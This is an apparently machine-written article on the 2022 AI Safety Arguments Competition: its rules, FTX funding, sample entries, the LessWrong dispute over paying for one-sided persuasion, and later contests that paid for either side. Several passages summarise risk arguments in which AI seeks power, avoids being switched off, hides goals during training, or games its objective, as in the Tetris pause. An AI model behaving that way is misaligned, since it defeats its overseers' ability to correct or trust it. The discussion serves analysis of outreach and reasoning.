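# The 2022 AI Safety Arguments Competition and the dispute over persuasive messaging about AI risk

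## What the competition asked for

The AI Safety Arguments Competition was a writing contest in spring 2022 that offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that the dangers of artificial intelligence are real and important. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, announced it in late April with Thomas Woodside, Oliver Zhang and others, under the title *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition*. They wanted paragraphs and slogans for outreach to officials, technology executives and machine learning researchers who did not yet take the subject seriously. Entries closed on 27 May.

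The organisers posted the announcement on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who study how to reason well and have written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members consider AI one of the top priorities. Regular readers of both sites already knew the arguments the organisers wanted, so they were expected to supply the entries, while most of the people the organisers hoped to reach did not read these sites.

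The launch post did not name an organisation. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, appeared only with the results, which were published in August 2022 in its announcement of another prize, *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*.

### The risk in question

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

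The organisers suggested six worries about AI as topics for entries. People might use AI to make or direct weapons. They might hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the ability to run their own affairs ("enfeeblement"). Designers might give a system a measurable target that differs from what they want, and the system might pursue the target (objective misspecification). A powerful system might fix one group's values in place for a very long time (value lock-in). Training might produce goals that nobody chose (emergent goals). A capable system might try to gain resources and control because they are useful for almost any goal (power-seeking).

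People who share these worries disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center for AI Safety asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Problem*, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, go much further and write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like the field's present methods. Contest entrants had to argue that the risk was real and important, but they did not have to estimate its probability or take a side in this disagreement. The organisers ruled out arguments for particular technical strategies.

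### Why the organisers wanted short arguments

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, few people outside the field had used a language model. The organisers believed that very few of the technologists, researchers and policymakers who thought about AI were thinking seriously about existential safety. They thought this reduced the amount of good safety research and might later make it hard to get anyone to deploy the solutions researchers found. Newcomers who wanted to learn why anyone was worried might have to read whole books or very long series of posts, because there were few good short introductions and some of those were out of date.

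The Center for AI Safety quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to show that a field can change its mind about an unfashionable idea. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, was considered "lunatic fringe", and people in the field "would literally just roll their eyes and just walk away". Every year fewer of them did. The Center hoped that fewer people would roll their eyes at AI safety too. It spoke of shifting the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without being dismissed. The Legg quotation came from one of the contest's winning entries.

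The comparison is weaker than it seems. By the Center's own account, talk of AGI became respectable because the systems improved and because the big laboratories put public relations work into it. A writing contest could supply something like the public relations, but not improvements that sceptics could see for themselves.

It is also unclear how dismissive researchers were. One entry on the EA Forum, a passage from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers in which 70 percent agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might pose a risk. In the same survey, 48 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority and 12 percent wanted less. These results do not suggest a dismissive field. In a forum exchange about the survey, Woodside, who posts as ThomasW and worked for Hendrycks, conceded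 that a claim about the field's attitude rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the machine learning community.

Woodside still thought the survey was weak evidence against the claim, because surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. Agreeing that an argument points to an important problem is also different from thinking that somebody should work on existential risk now, and more than 60 percent of respondents had rated Russell's problem a low concern for the present. This reading of the numbers seems fair, but it means that the evidence for the diagnosis behind the contest was largely one researcher's impressions, along with a six-year-old survey that people could read either way.

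### The rules

Each entry had to address at least one of three audiences, and the organisers set out what they assumed about each.

The organisers thought policymakers might not know the latest advances or have the background to follow the technical details, so they would probably focus on the effects on society and on which policies could help. Tech executives would be highly educated and know about the latest technology, but would not understand its inner workings. They would read to decide which projects to fund and whom to hire. Machine learning researchers would know the state of the art well. Some would already have heard about existential risk and done nothing about it, and they might want to know what the arguments meant for their own research.

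The organisers thought that some arguments could work for more than one audience but that addressing all three at once would be difficult. Researchers seem the hardest to persuade. An official who is new to the argument may only need to hear it, but a researcher who has heard it and was unconvinced needs a better version or an answer to their objection.

Entries came in two forms. The first was a paragraph of any length that had to give an "intuitive and compelling" explanation of existential risk from AI. It could describe one of the hazards above, make a philosophical or moral point, answer a common misconception, quote a well-known thinker, or use analogy, imagery or examples. The organisers linked to a collection of existing paragraphs and asked entrants to write better ones.

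The second form was the one-liner, a memorable point about AI safety in 25 words or fewer. That left room for a claim and perhaps one reason for it. It did not have to be a full sentence, and slogans and evocative phrases were welcome. One of the organisers' examples, which they described as unrefined, was "Inventing machines that are smarter than us is playing with fire." This is easy to remember, but it gives no reason to think the comparison with fire is a good one.

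Originality mattered less than in most writing contests. Entrants could submit other people's words if they cited the source, and the organisers said they might give a prize to the original author as well as the entrant. Anyone could adapt another person's entry by replying to it, and the prize would then depend on how significant and new the adaptation was. If two entries were extremely similar, the earlier one would normally get the credit.

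Most of the practical rules followed from running the contest in a comment thread. Entrants posted each entry as a separate public comment, or sent it through a form, and gave:

- the original source, if the words were not their own
- a source for any factual claims
- the intended audience or audiences

People could submit as many entries as they liked, and the organisers noted that someone with several very good ones could win a sizeable share of the money. They expected to split the $20,000 among roughly 20 to 40 winning entries, an average of $500 to $1,000 each. They received more than 800 submissions.

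The organisers announced that they would judge entries on "effectiveness and epistemic soundness". Epistemic soundness meant that an argument was accurate and did not mislead, and a separate sentence repeated that arguments "must not be misleading". The announcement did not explain how the organisers would weigh the two criteria against each other. A contest for slogans will attract many entries that do well on one criterion and badly on the other, such as vivid lines that slightly overstate the case or careful lines that nobody remembers.

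The organisers promised to test the arguments on each of the three audiences (officials, executives and researchers) and collect feedback, but only after the competition had ended. The rules therefore made no provision for these audiences' reactions to guide the choice of winners. The judges, who already accepted the arguments' conclusion, could only estimate how effective each argument would be.

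Anyone who accepted a prize agreed to put the winning text in the public domain. The organisers planned to collect the best entries in a public repository, combine them into longer summaries, and use them in outreach projects after testing them on the target audiences. They also promised a second contest, about a month later, for longer "AI risk executive summaries". It opened in August as the bounty for explainers, offering $2,000 each to up to ten winners.

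### Who paid

The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that focused on humanity's long-term prospects. The organisers thanked the fund's regranting programme in the launch post. Nuño Sempere's copy of the fund's grant data, *ftx grants*, lists $40,000 for an "AI Risk Public Materials Competition", which was to fund two competitions producing better public materials on existential risk from AI. That equals the combined total of the two $20,000 prize pools.

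Under regranting, the fund gave other people a budget and let them find projects. According to a June update from the FTX Future Fund (2022), the programme began as a pilot with 20 people in late February and grew to more than 100 in early April, a few weeks before the contest opened. Each regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to direct. Staff checked the proposals, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000, as the contest's grant was, and together they came to only about $2 million.

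The contest was funded by a small, quick grant from a programme meant to help new projects start easily. Another regrant on the same list gave the research group AI Impacts $250,000 to repeat the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which would provide more current information on the attitudes the contest was trying to change.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The two online copies of the August post now differ slightly. The terms in the LessWrong copy bar FTX employees from winning and protect FTX from liability, while the EA Forum copy names the Center for AI Safety instead of FTX in both terms. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy, the Center for AI Safety told a reader that the bounty for explainers was still running, "now funded by a different source".

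### "Convince" and "legible"

The organisers' statement of their aim also exists in two versions. In the forum post they wrote that, to reduce the risk from AI, "it's essential that we convince relevant stakeholders sooner rather than later". A later web version of the announcement, which dates from after the deadline, has a different second half: it is essential to "make the crucialty of safety legible to relevant stakeholders". (The odd noun is in the original.)

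An attempt to convince an official succeeds only if the official accepts the view, while an attempt to make the case legible succeeds if the official can read and assess it, even if they then reject it. The difference matters because critics on LessWrong objected specifically to the contest paying people to persuade.

Little else about the contest's purpose changed with the verb. In the web version, the organisers kept the same three audiences and criteria, still asked for "compelling" paragraphs and "resounding" one-liners, and still offered money only for arguments that the risk is real. An entrant who had read only that version would have had no reason to write anything different. The EA Forum copy still has "convince", although the organisers updated it with a link to the winners.

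The August bounty asked for "explainers", where the spring contest had asked for arguments. It defined explainers as coherent pieces that draw on several sources and that a person could follow without having read LessWrong, the EA Forum or a technical paper on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety said it would not reward work it believed to be false or misleading, and that it did not expect to agree with every claim in the pieces it paid for. But the first kind of work it listed was still an executive summary making the case for the importance of AI safety.

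## The winning entries and how they argue

In August 2022 the organisers released about 80 of the more than 800 entries. According to the Center for AI Safety, 29 volunteers made a first selection, and its own team then reviewed the entries by hand and checked their facts. The Center did not explain how it divided the work among the volunteers or how they scored the entries.

The competition had at least twice as many winners as originally planned. The Center split the money unevenly among them, and the average prize was around $250, at most half the average implied by the original rules.

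During the judging, Woodside, commenting as ThomasW, responded to a suspicion that well-known forum users would win by saying that the judges did not look at submitters' names or upvotes. They did consider the name of anyone an entry quoted, because a line from Stephen Hawking "can add some ethos to the outside world". This makes sense if the aim is to persuade, since an official may well listen to Hawking. But his name adds little to an argument's soundness, because he was a physicist with no special knowledge of AI.

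The winners appeared in a spreadsheet, in random order. Its format came from AI researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of systems that satisfied their stated objective without doing what their designers intended. When a reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, Woodside replied that the organisers did not have enough data to rank the top 80 accurately, although some were certainly better than others. Woodside also doubted that an objective order existed, because the best argument depends on the audience and the point being made. The organisers had tried sorting the entries into categories, but too many fitted more than one.

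The entries could have been ranked separately for each audience with data on how officials, executives and researchers reacted. The promised audience tests would have provided this, but the Center reported none with the results. One EA Forum commenter who tried the list on somebody thought it had not worked very well by itself, and suspected it looked better to people who already knew the ideas. The Center called the list a set of points "to riff on in other work". It asked anyone who wanted to use the arguments in public to contact it first, because outreach carries risks and depends on knowing the audience.

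### Kinds of argument

The Center's announcement identifies only one winner, the entry with Shane Legg's remark about researchers rolling their eyes. Hundreds of other entries are still public in the two forum threads, but the threads do not show which ones won.

The entry with the Legg remark, from the EA Forum thread *AI Safety Arguments Competition*, is probably the winner. It is aimed at policymakers and tech executives and begins with a 1960s passage by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. That includes designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile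 enough to tell them how to control it. The entrant then wrote that history had proved Good right, because far more people now took the concern seriously, and quoted Legg as an example.

Good's passage contains a real argument, but it has a gap. A machine that can improve its own design will not set off an intelligence explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The Legg quotation is a poor fit because Legg was describing how researchers had come to take artificial general intelligence seriously, not the worry that people might lose control of it. Even if he had meant that worry, its growing popularity would not prove it correct. The Center used the same quotation more carefully, as a parallel.

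Many entrants relied on quotations, which vary widely in how much reasoning they contain. Hawking's prediction that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity contains none. A quotation from Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, describes a mechanism. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of something outside its objective for a tiny gain in something the objective includes. A route planner scored only on speed, for example, would accept any amount of danger to save a second. Readers can follow this reasoning without trusting Russell, but they need some mathematical background, so the quotation suits researchers better than officials.

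Other entrants pointed to past technologies that experts had dismissed. They often quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Such cases are a good answer to someone who says human-level AI is impossible. But they are weak evidence that it is coming soon, because the entrants picked famous mistakes and left out the many technologies, such as fusion power, that have taken longer than their supporters expected.

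Some entries answered a common objection. One entrant responded to the question of why people could not just switch off a dangerous AI by asking why nobody could switch off bitcoin. Bitcoin has no single off button, and many people would oppose an attempt to shut it down. The reply works for a system that already runs on many computers or that many people depend on. It is less convincing for a new model in one company's data centre, because the company has something like an off button.

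Entrants also described failures that had already happened. In one story for policymakers, an AI mastered Tetris, played until the game became impossibly fast, and paused it just before losing, so that it could never lose. The programmer Tom Murphy did report such a pause in 2013, in a program that learned to play Nintendo games, but his program stacked the Tetris pieces poorly. Exaggerating its skill suits a warning about superhuman AI, but the true story would have made the point about badly chosen objectives just as well.

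### The gorilla example

Analogies with animals were very common in the threads, and the organisers had supplied one themselves. Among the sample one-liners in *Safety Arguments*, the web version of the announcement, is a line based on Russell: intelligence is power, and people have "total control of the fate of gorillas" because they are smarter, not because they are stronger. The line does not mention AI. To get from it to the conclusion that AI could be an existential risk, a reader has to accept roughly four premises:

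1. People will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. A much more intelligent group can gain control over a less intelligent one.
3. The AI's aims will differ from human aims in ways that matter.
4. People will not manage to correct those aims, or stop the AI, in time.

The gorilla line gives evidence only for the second claim. It is a single example, though a vivid one, and it rules out the common mistake of equating power with physical strength. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but they survive only where people leave them enough forest.

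The gorilla example doesn't straightforwardly support even the second premise. People had much the same brains 50,000 years ago but nothing like total control over gorillas. They gained it through farming, guns, chainsaws and large organised societies, which took thousands of years to build. A clever person alone in the forest would have no such control. Defenders of the analogy can answer that intelligence produced all these things. One entrant used a passage from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that makes this argument about guns and money. Defenders can also say that an AI would not have to start from nothing, because it could learn from what people have written and run as many copies. This is a good answer, but it depends on facts about computers that are not part of the gorilla example.

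The gorilla example also shows how much the argument depends on its third premise. People harmed gorillas in pursuit of land, timber and meat, not out of a wish to harm them. But people have also protected mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand. People had the power to destroy them in both periods, and the difference came from what people wanted. An argument that AI will be dangerous therefore has to address its goals as well as its power.

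Other entries did explain how an AI could do harm without malice. Several used a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. One entrant adapted it by comparing people who assume that advanced AI would preserve humanity to ants who assume that a property developer would preserve their nest. The comparison assumes that the AI would care about people as little as a developer cares about ants, which won't be obvious to an engineer who hopes to train it to care more.

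A longer entry on the EA Forum, partly by Joshua Clymer, tried to cover all four premises in two paragraphs. The argument is that companies and governments will want AI that can carry out creative plans, and that progress in language models and game-playing systems makes human-level AI likely this century. Gaining resources, staying in operation and removing opposition help with a wide variety of goals, so highly capable systems will tend to do these things by default. Most developers would not want such a system, but it may seem safe until it becomes more capable, and developers in a race may not take enough care. Each of these steps is open to dispute, and a sceptic could say which one they reject. This is harder with the gorilla line, because its most doubtful premises are unstated. The longer version is also much less memorable and too long for a slide.

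### Checking the facts

Three factual claims from the LessWrong thread give an idea of how much checking the Center's team had to do.

An entry for policymakers recalled that in 1903, less than ten weeks before heavier-than-air flight happened, *The New York Times* thought it would take one to ten million years. The dates are right. The editorial appeared on 9 October, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December. But the figure was a joke at Langley's expense, based on how long birds might have needed to evolve wings. The editorial is fair evidence of how ridiculous flight seemed to some educated people, but the writer was not making a serious forecast, so it is a poor guide to how reliable forecasts are.

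Another entry described researchers who had built an AI to find less toxic drugs, then retrained it to do the opposite. It said the AI produced 40,000 toxic molecules within six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The entrant cited a tweet, but Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their software normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic, and they changed the scoring to reward toxicity. The 40,000 molecules were those that scored above their threshold, and they included other known chemical weapons besides VX. The researchers did not make or test any of them, so the entrant should have written "predicted to be toxic". Someone who wanted to use one would also have to synthesise it, which is often the difficult part. With the wording corrected, the example is sound, but it concerns people misusing AI and does not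 support the idea that an AI might pursue aims of its own.

The third claim was that experts on average estimate a "10-20% (?)" probability of human extinction from unaligned AI this century. The question mark is in the original, and the entry cited no source. Entrants on the EA Forum gave lower numbers. One quoted the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which half the respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance that the long-term outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another cited crowd forecasts of about 5 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI this century and 2.5 percent for extinction. The estimates in the three entries differed by up to a factor of eight.

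In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. They asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes, with no time limit. The median answer to that question was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent.

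The entrant's guess is fairly close to the means, but a minority of researchers raised the means by giving very high answers. The typical researcher gave a lower figure, and the questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more" would be a more accurate line for an official, and would still be alarming enough.

A fourth entry turned an opinion of Yudkowsky's into a slogan and made it sound more certain. Yudkowsky had written that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, calling this "my current opinion" and adding that no precise calculation was possible. The entrant wrote that such jumps are "proven possible, known to occur frequently", and have a long history. The entrant posted the original underneath, so readers could compare the two, but an official who received only the slogan would not have known that it began as one person's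 opinion.

### The bounty for explainers

In its August bounty, the Center for AI Safety asked for longer pieces, which have room for premises and caveats. It accepted new articles, videos, podcasts and infographics until the end of December 2022, and expected most winners to take less than half an hour to read or watch. The topics it especially wanted included deception by AI systems, power-seeking, and the damage that persuasive AI could do to people's ability to reason. The Center said the best pieces would probably suit either intelligent people who knew nothing about machine learning or researchers in the field.

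One commenter thought the $2,000 prizes were too small because an excellent piece might take more than 100 hours, which would make the pay less than $20 an hour. Another offered to write up an expert's explanations, saying a non-expert would know better what newcomers find confusing.

When the Center mentioned the bounty's new funder, it also said that it had been awarding prizes throughout and would post the results in January. Someone later asked in the LessWrong thread whether the results were out, but got no answer there.

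## The dispute over persuasion and truth-seeking

LessWrong readers began arguing about the contest well before anyone had won a prize. Most commenters under the EA Forum copy of *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition* posted entries, but on LessWrong, a user whom others addressed as John complained that the project sounded "epistemically absolutely awful", meaning a terrible way to help people form accurate beliefs. John objected that the organisers were paying for arguments that were "convincing (rather than true)", that nobody could win money by arguing that AI risk was no big deal, and that the organisers wanted one-liners.

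### The complaint and the frontpage

John did not want LessWrong to remove the post and thought the contest might be worth running anyway. He thought a community should attach a "mild stigma" to this sort of project, so that people do not start one lightly but still go ahead when it is clearly worthwhile. He called this a complaint-tax. One advantage is that people can complain without having to work out whether the project does more good than harm overall.

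The site's moderators had put the announcement on the frontpage, LessWrong's promoted section, as they had with earlier writing contests. Frontpage posts must be broadly relevant to the site's interests, timeless, and written to explain rather than persuade. After reading the comments, the moderator Raemon moved the announcement to the less visible personal blog section. One commenter pointed out that the post only asked other people to persuade, but thought the principle obviously applied. Another moderator agreed with the move and admitted not having thought very hard about the issue before. A contest with a deadline also isn't timeless, but the moderators had made exceptions for prizes because they felt prizes deserved to be seen.

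John did not regard the move as a verdict on the contest's value. In his view, the standard rules put projects with bad epistemics at a disadvantage, which people can accept if they think their project is worth it. But in this case the disadvantage might not fall on the organisers alone. They needed good writers, and the best-informed ones were reading LessWrong. A user called trevor later argued that the site's norms against outreach had caused a controversy that drove talented writers away. Trevor gave no evidence for this, and the contest did not lack entries, though Woodside, posting as TW123, thought nearly all of them were "not very good".

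### The organisers' defence

Sidney Hough, one of the organisers, replied to John that the rules excluded misleading arguments and that the organisers wanted "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". On this view, John had set up a false choice. Many sound arguments are boring or hard to follow, so organisers can pay for the clear ones without rewarding falsehood.

Hough also doubted that a good discussion has to treat both sides equally, especially in a community where opinion already leaned heavily one way. Hough thought it would be worse if misleading arguments went unchallenged, but the organisers were vetting entries as they came in. They were planning outreach projects, not a debate among LessWrong readers about whether the risk was real, and Hough thought the prizes should reflect how useful an argument was for outreach. Another commenter said more bluntly that the goal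 was to spread the truth, which the community had already found.

This is a reasonable defence of the contest as outreach. A health department that wants better leaflets about vaccines doesn't usually commission leaflets against them. But the department can cite large trials that outsiders have checked, while in 2022 the case for existential risk from AI rested mostly on arguments. The officials and researchers these arguments were meant to persuade would have been right to ask how the community had reached its conclusion.

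There was also less outreach than Hough's reply suggested. Woodside later wrote that the organisers never intended to use the contest for direct outreach and never did, though people had used some of its ideas and anecdotes in various places. Woodside found the contest less useful than hoped and remembered it as "very controversial on LW", essentially because it seemed too much like political advocacy.

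Some readers thought the organisers should admit to practising the "dark arts", rationalist slang for techniques that persuade people by means other than good reasons. One commenter said the post would be less off-putting if everyone understood it as dark arts. Another replied that everyone would have to share that understanding and that, judging by Hough's comments, the organisers did not.

### Why true statements can still mislead

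Hough's promise to vet the entries dealt with false and misleading claims, but John had also complained that the money went to one side. Many LessWrong readers knew this problem from two essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, *The Bottom Line* and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*

In the first, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp suggest which box it is, but none is completely reliable. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that point to box B. The arguer would have written the opposite conclusion if the other owner had paid more, so a buyer can't learn anything from the bottom line about where the diamond is.

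In the second essay, the buyer cannot look at the boxes and has to rely on the arguer, who cannot lie but can leave things out. If the arguer mentions a blue stamp, the stamp is real evidence. But the buyer also knows that the arguer would have mentioned any other good sign and kept quiet about the bad ones. Evidence chosen this way by someone who wants a particular conclusion is called filtered evidence, and the listener has to take that choice into account.

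The same reasoning applies to a contest. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is high, and then hears that a paid contest has produced 80 good arguments that it is. Hundreds of practised writers competing for $20,000 would probably manage this whether or not the risk was high. Say the probability is 0.95 if the risk is high and 0.80 if it is low. By Bayes' rule, the official should now believe that the risk is high with probability

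(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 11.7 percent.

The 80 arguments changed the official's estimate by less than two percentage points. The official would have learned more if the contest had paid both sides and fair judges had found the arguments for high risk stronger. Suppose judges would reach that verdict with probability 0.7 if the risk is high and 0.3 if it is low. The verdict would then raise the official's probability that the risk is high from 10 percent to about 21 percent. But if everyone knows in advance which side the judges will prefer, the two probabilities are almost equal and the official learns very little from the verdict.

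Reading the arguments can change the official's estimate much more than just hearing that they exist, because people can learn from an argument that something follows from what they already believe. Suppose the official's 10 percent came from multiplying three guesses: a 50 percent chance that people build AI much smarter than themselves, a 40 percent chance that its aims then differ from theirs in ways that matter, and a 50 percent chance that they fail to correct it in time. In one entry, the official reads why a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The official had not thought of this and, after checking the reasoning, raises the last guess to 80 percent, which brings the overall estimate to 16 percent. It does not matter that somebody was paid to write the entry, because the official can follow the steps without trusting the writer.

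The filter still matters because it affects which arguments the official doesn't see. There might be an equally good argument that ordinary training gives AI systems roughly the aims their developers want, which would cut the second guess from 40 to 20 percent. An official who read both arguments would end up at 8 percent, lower than at the start. Someone who read only the contest's entries would stay at 16 percent, even if every sentence in them were true, so fact-checking the entries would not solve the problem. One-liners make the problem worse because they have few steps to check, so the reader has to trust whoever chose them.

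### The case from necessity

Other commenters thought the situation was too urgent for these scruples. One argued that careful, rational persuasion had failed so far, while persuasion for its own sake had a far better record. If the world was literally ending and political persuasion was needed to prevent it, this commenter said, the rational thing was surely to ask LessWrong users for help, since most of the people who knew the arguments best were there. Another wrote, "We're out of time. This is what serious political activism involves."

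A third commenter said that most movements have people working full time on slogans and on which terms persuade best. In this commenter's view, the contest was unusual only in doing this openly, and it was "only natural" for a movement that had made up its mind and now had policy goals. Another commenter, annoyed, replied that the same argument would excuse anything movements commonly do, including throwing out dissidents. This critic did not think the contest would do much harm and agreed that AI might call for extraordinary measures, but worried about the attitude and about a valid objection being answered with the claim that everyone else does it too.

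The exchange then turned to what rationality is for. One side held that it means doing what it takes to achieve your goals, using "propaganda" if necessary, and that a contest banning deception could only improve people's beliefs. The other side saw a difference between winning systematically and doing whatever it takes, but said the difference would take too long to explain.

The argument from necessity starts from the claim that catastrophe is near, which is very close to the claim the contest was meant to spread. If that claim is wrong, a community that has relaxed its standards because of it will find it harder to notice the mistake. The argument also assumes that persuasion for its own sake works better on officials and machine learning researchers, but nobody in the thread offered data to show this, and these audiences may be good at spotting such persuasion.

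Still, the argument is a good answer to anyone who would refuse to persuade people whatever the stakes. John did not hold that view, and said so in his reply. He said that the contest could stay on the site, and that complaining about something while going ahead with it is often the right response.

### Ideas for a different contest

Hough had asked for concrete suggestions, and one commenter proposed giving half the prize money to compelling arguments against AI safety. The commenter said that the standard complaint that people should focus on AI's present harms would not win. A better entry would argue that more capable models may one day help people think about these problems, which makes working on them now less valuable. A moderator also liked the idea of paying both sides, and thought it might even be more convincing to sceptics, because they could see the best arguments against AI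 risk that the prize had attracted.

Another commenter called this a really bad idea because it meant spending money on "rhetorically optimised tools for the other side", which the commenter distinguished from looking for flaws in your own position. The commenter added that the two halves might cancel out. The proposer answered that this would happen only if truth made no difference, and that if AI is dangerous, the side arguing so should be able to find better arguments.

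Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is widely read on LessWrong, had developed this idea in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). Alexander called violence, rhetoric and storytelling symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least under good conditions, because people who are right can find better evidence and stronger arguments. A side that relies on symmetric weapons can win only if it happens to have more money or better writers.

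A contest can use slogans or arguments with steps that readers can check. A slogan about playing with fire would work about as well for someone who wanted to ban a harmless technology. A checkable argument works better for the side that is right, provided readers have the time and knowledge to check it. If they don't, as may be the case for an official with ten minutes between meetings, even a good argument persuades mostly by sounding good.

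Another person wanted to pay for refutations of the posted arguments, since the aim was to produce truth rather than fairness to both sides. This would have cost less than a second contest and exposed weak entries before anyone used them. Hough was open to accepting arguments on both sides and promised to discuss it with the group, but the contest continued to pay for only one side.

John suggested asking for fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion. Another commenter asked how anyone would grade that. Persuasion is easy to measure by showing people an argument and seeing whether they take AI risk more seriously on a five-point scale. The best answer in the thread was an intellectual Turing test, named by the economist Bryan Caplan, which checks whether someone can state a view so well that its holders take them for one of their own. In the contest version, people would read an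 entry and then take a multiple-choice test on how someone worried about AI would think.

A reader can pass such a test and still disagree, so a writer gains nothing by pushing people further than the reasons justify. If the reasoning is good, some of the people who understand it will be persuaded anyway. The proposer acknowledged that people might lose interest before they understood anything. A short entry could instead aim to make them look into the subject further. At worst, some people would then waste time on a question that LessWrong had already spent about 20 years on. Of all the suggestions, this one fits outreach best, because it does not require anybody to fund the opposition. However, it would have needed test subjects from the three audiences during the judging, and the organisers had planned to involve them only afterwards.

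### Contests that paid for either side

Five months after the spring contest opened, the Future Fund, whose regranting programme had paid for the contest, tried something close to the two-sided design with much more money. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for anyone who could change its mind about AI. The fund published its own probabilities, and Beckstead said it would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them up or down to a set threshold.

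| Claim | The fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| People develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| People develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The Future Fund offered larger prizes for bigger changes, up to the full $1.5 million for moving the first estimate below 3 percent or above 75 percent.

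These prizes also rewarded persuasion, but entrants had to persuade the fund that was offering them. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not examined enough, and that a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions on AI would admit an error. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to review some entries and say whether any losing entrant should have won.

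One commenter saw a risk in this design too. The fund had not explained in much detail why it held its views, so entrants might attack arguments it did not rely on. The fund might then conclude that nobody had found a flaw even with $1.5 million on offer, and become more confident for no good reason. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest reached that point. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

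Beckstead pointed entrants to a similar contest that Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, was planning for 2023. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, by Jason Schukraft, reports that six of the 135 entries shared $225,000. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many people in AI safety believed. David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to hide other goals, at under 1 percent by default. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who won one of the two $50,000 first prizes, argued that if people expected AI to kill them or make them very rich within a few decades, they would have less reason to save and real interest rates would be high, which they were not.

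Schukraft noted that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries. They rejected the conclusions of some entries but liked their crisp arguments, which were easier for others to engage with. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for a forecasting tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

So a funder worried about AI did pay for good arguments that it should worry less, an idea some of John's critics had thought perverse. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* on the EA Forum asked how the contest had changed the funder's views, and was told that the winning entries together had not moved the judges a great deal. The judges may have been stubborn, or they may have already known the arguments and allowed for them. Either way, long essays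 for professional grantmakers are a poor substitute for something an official could read in two minutes.

Paying for criticism does not guarantee the most important criticism. In 2022 effective altruists also ran a contest for criticism of their movement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the contest in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. After FTX collapsed, a reader returned to the post to say it had aged well. The reader wrote that the top prizes had gone to long, tidy essays with small suggestions on familiar topics, while the judges had passed over an entry about conflicts of interest that hinted at the actual problem.

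### Courage and the Overton window

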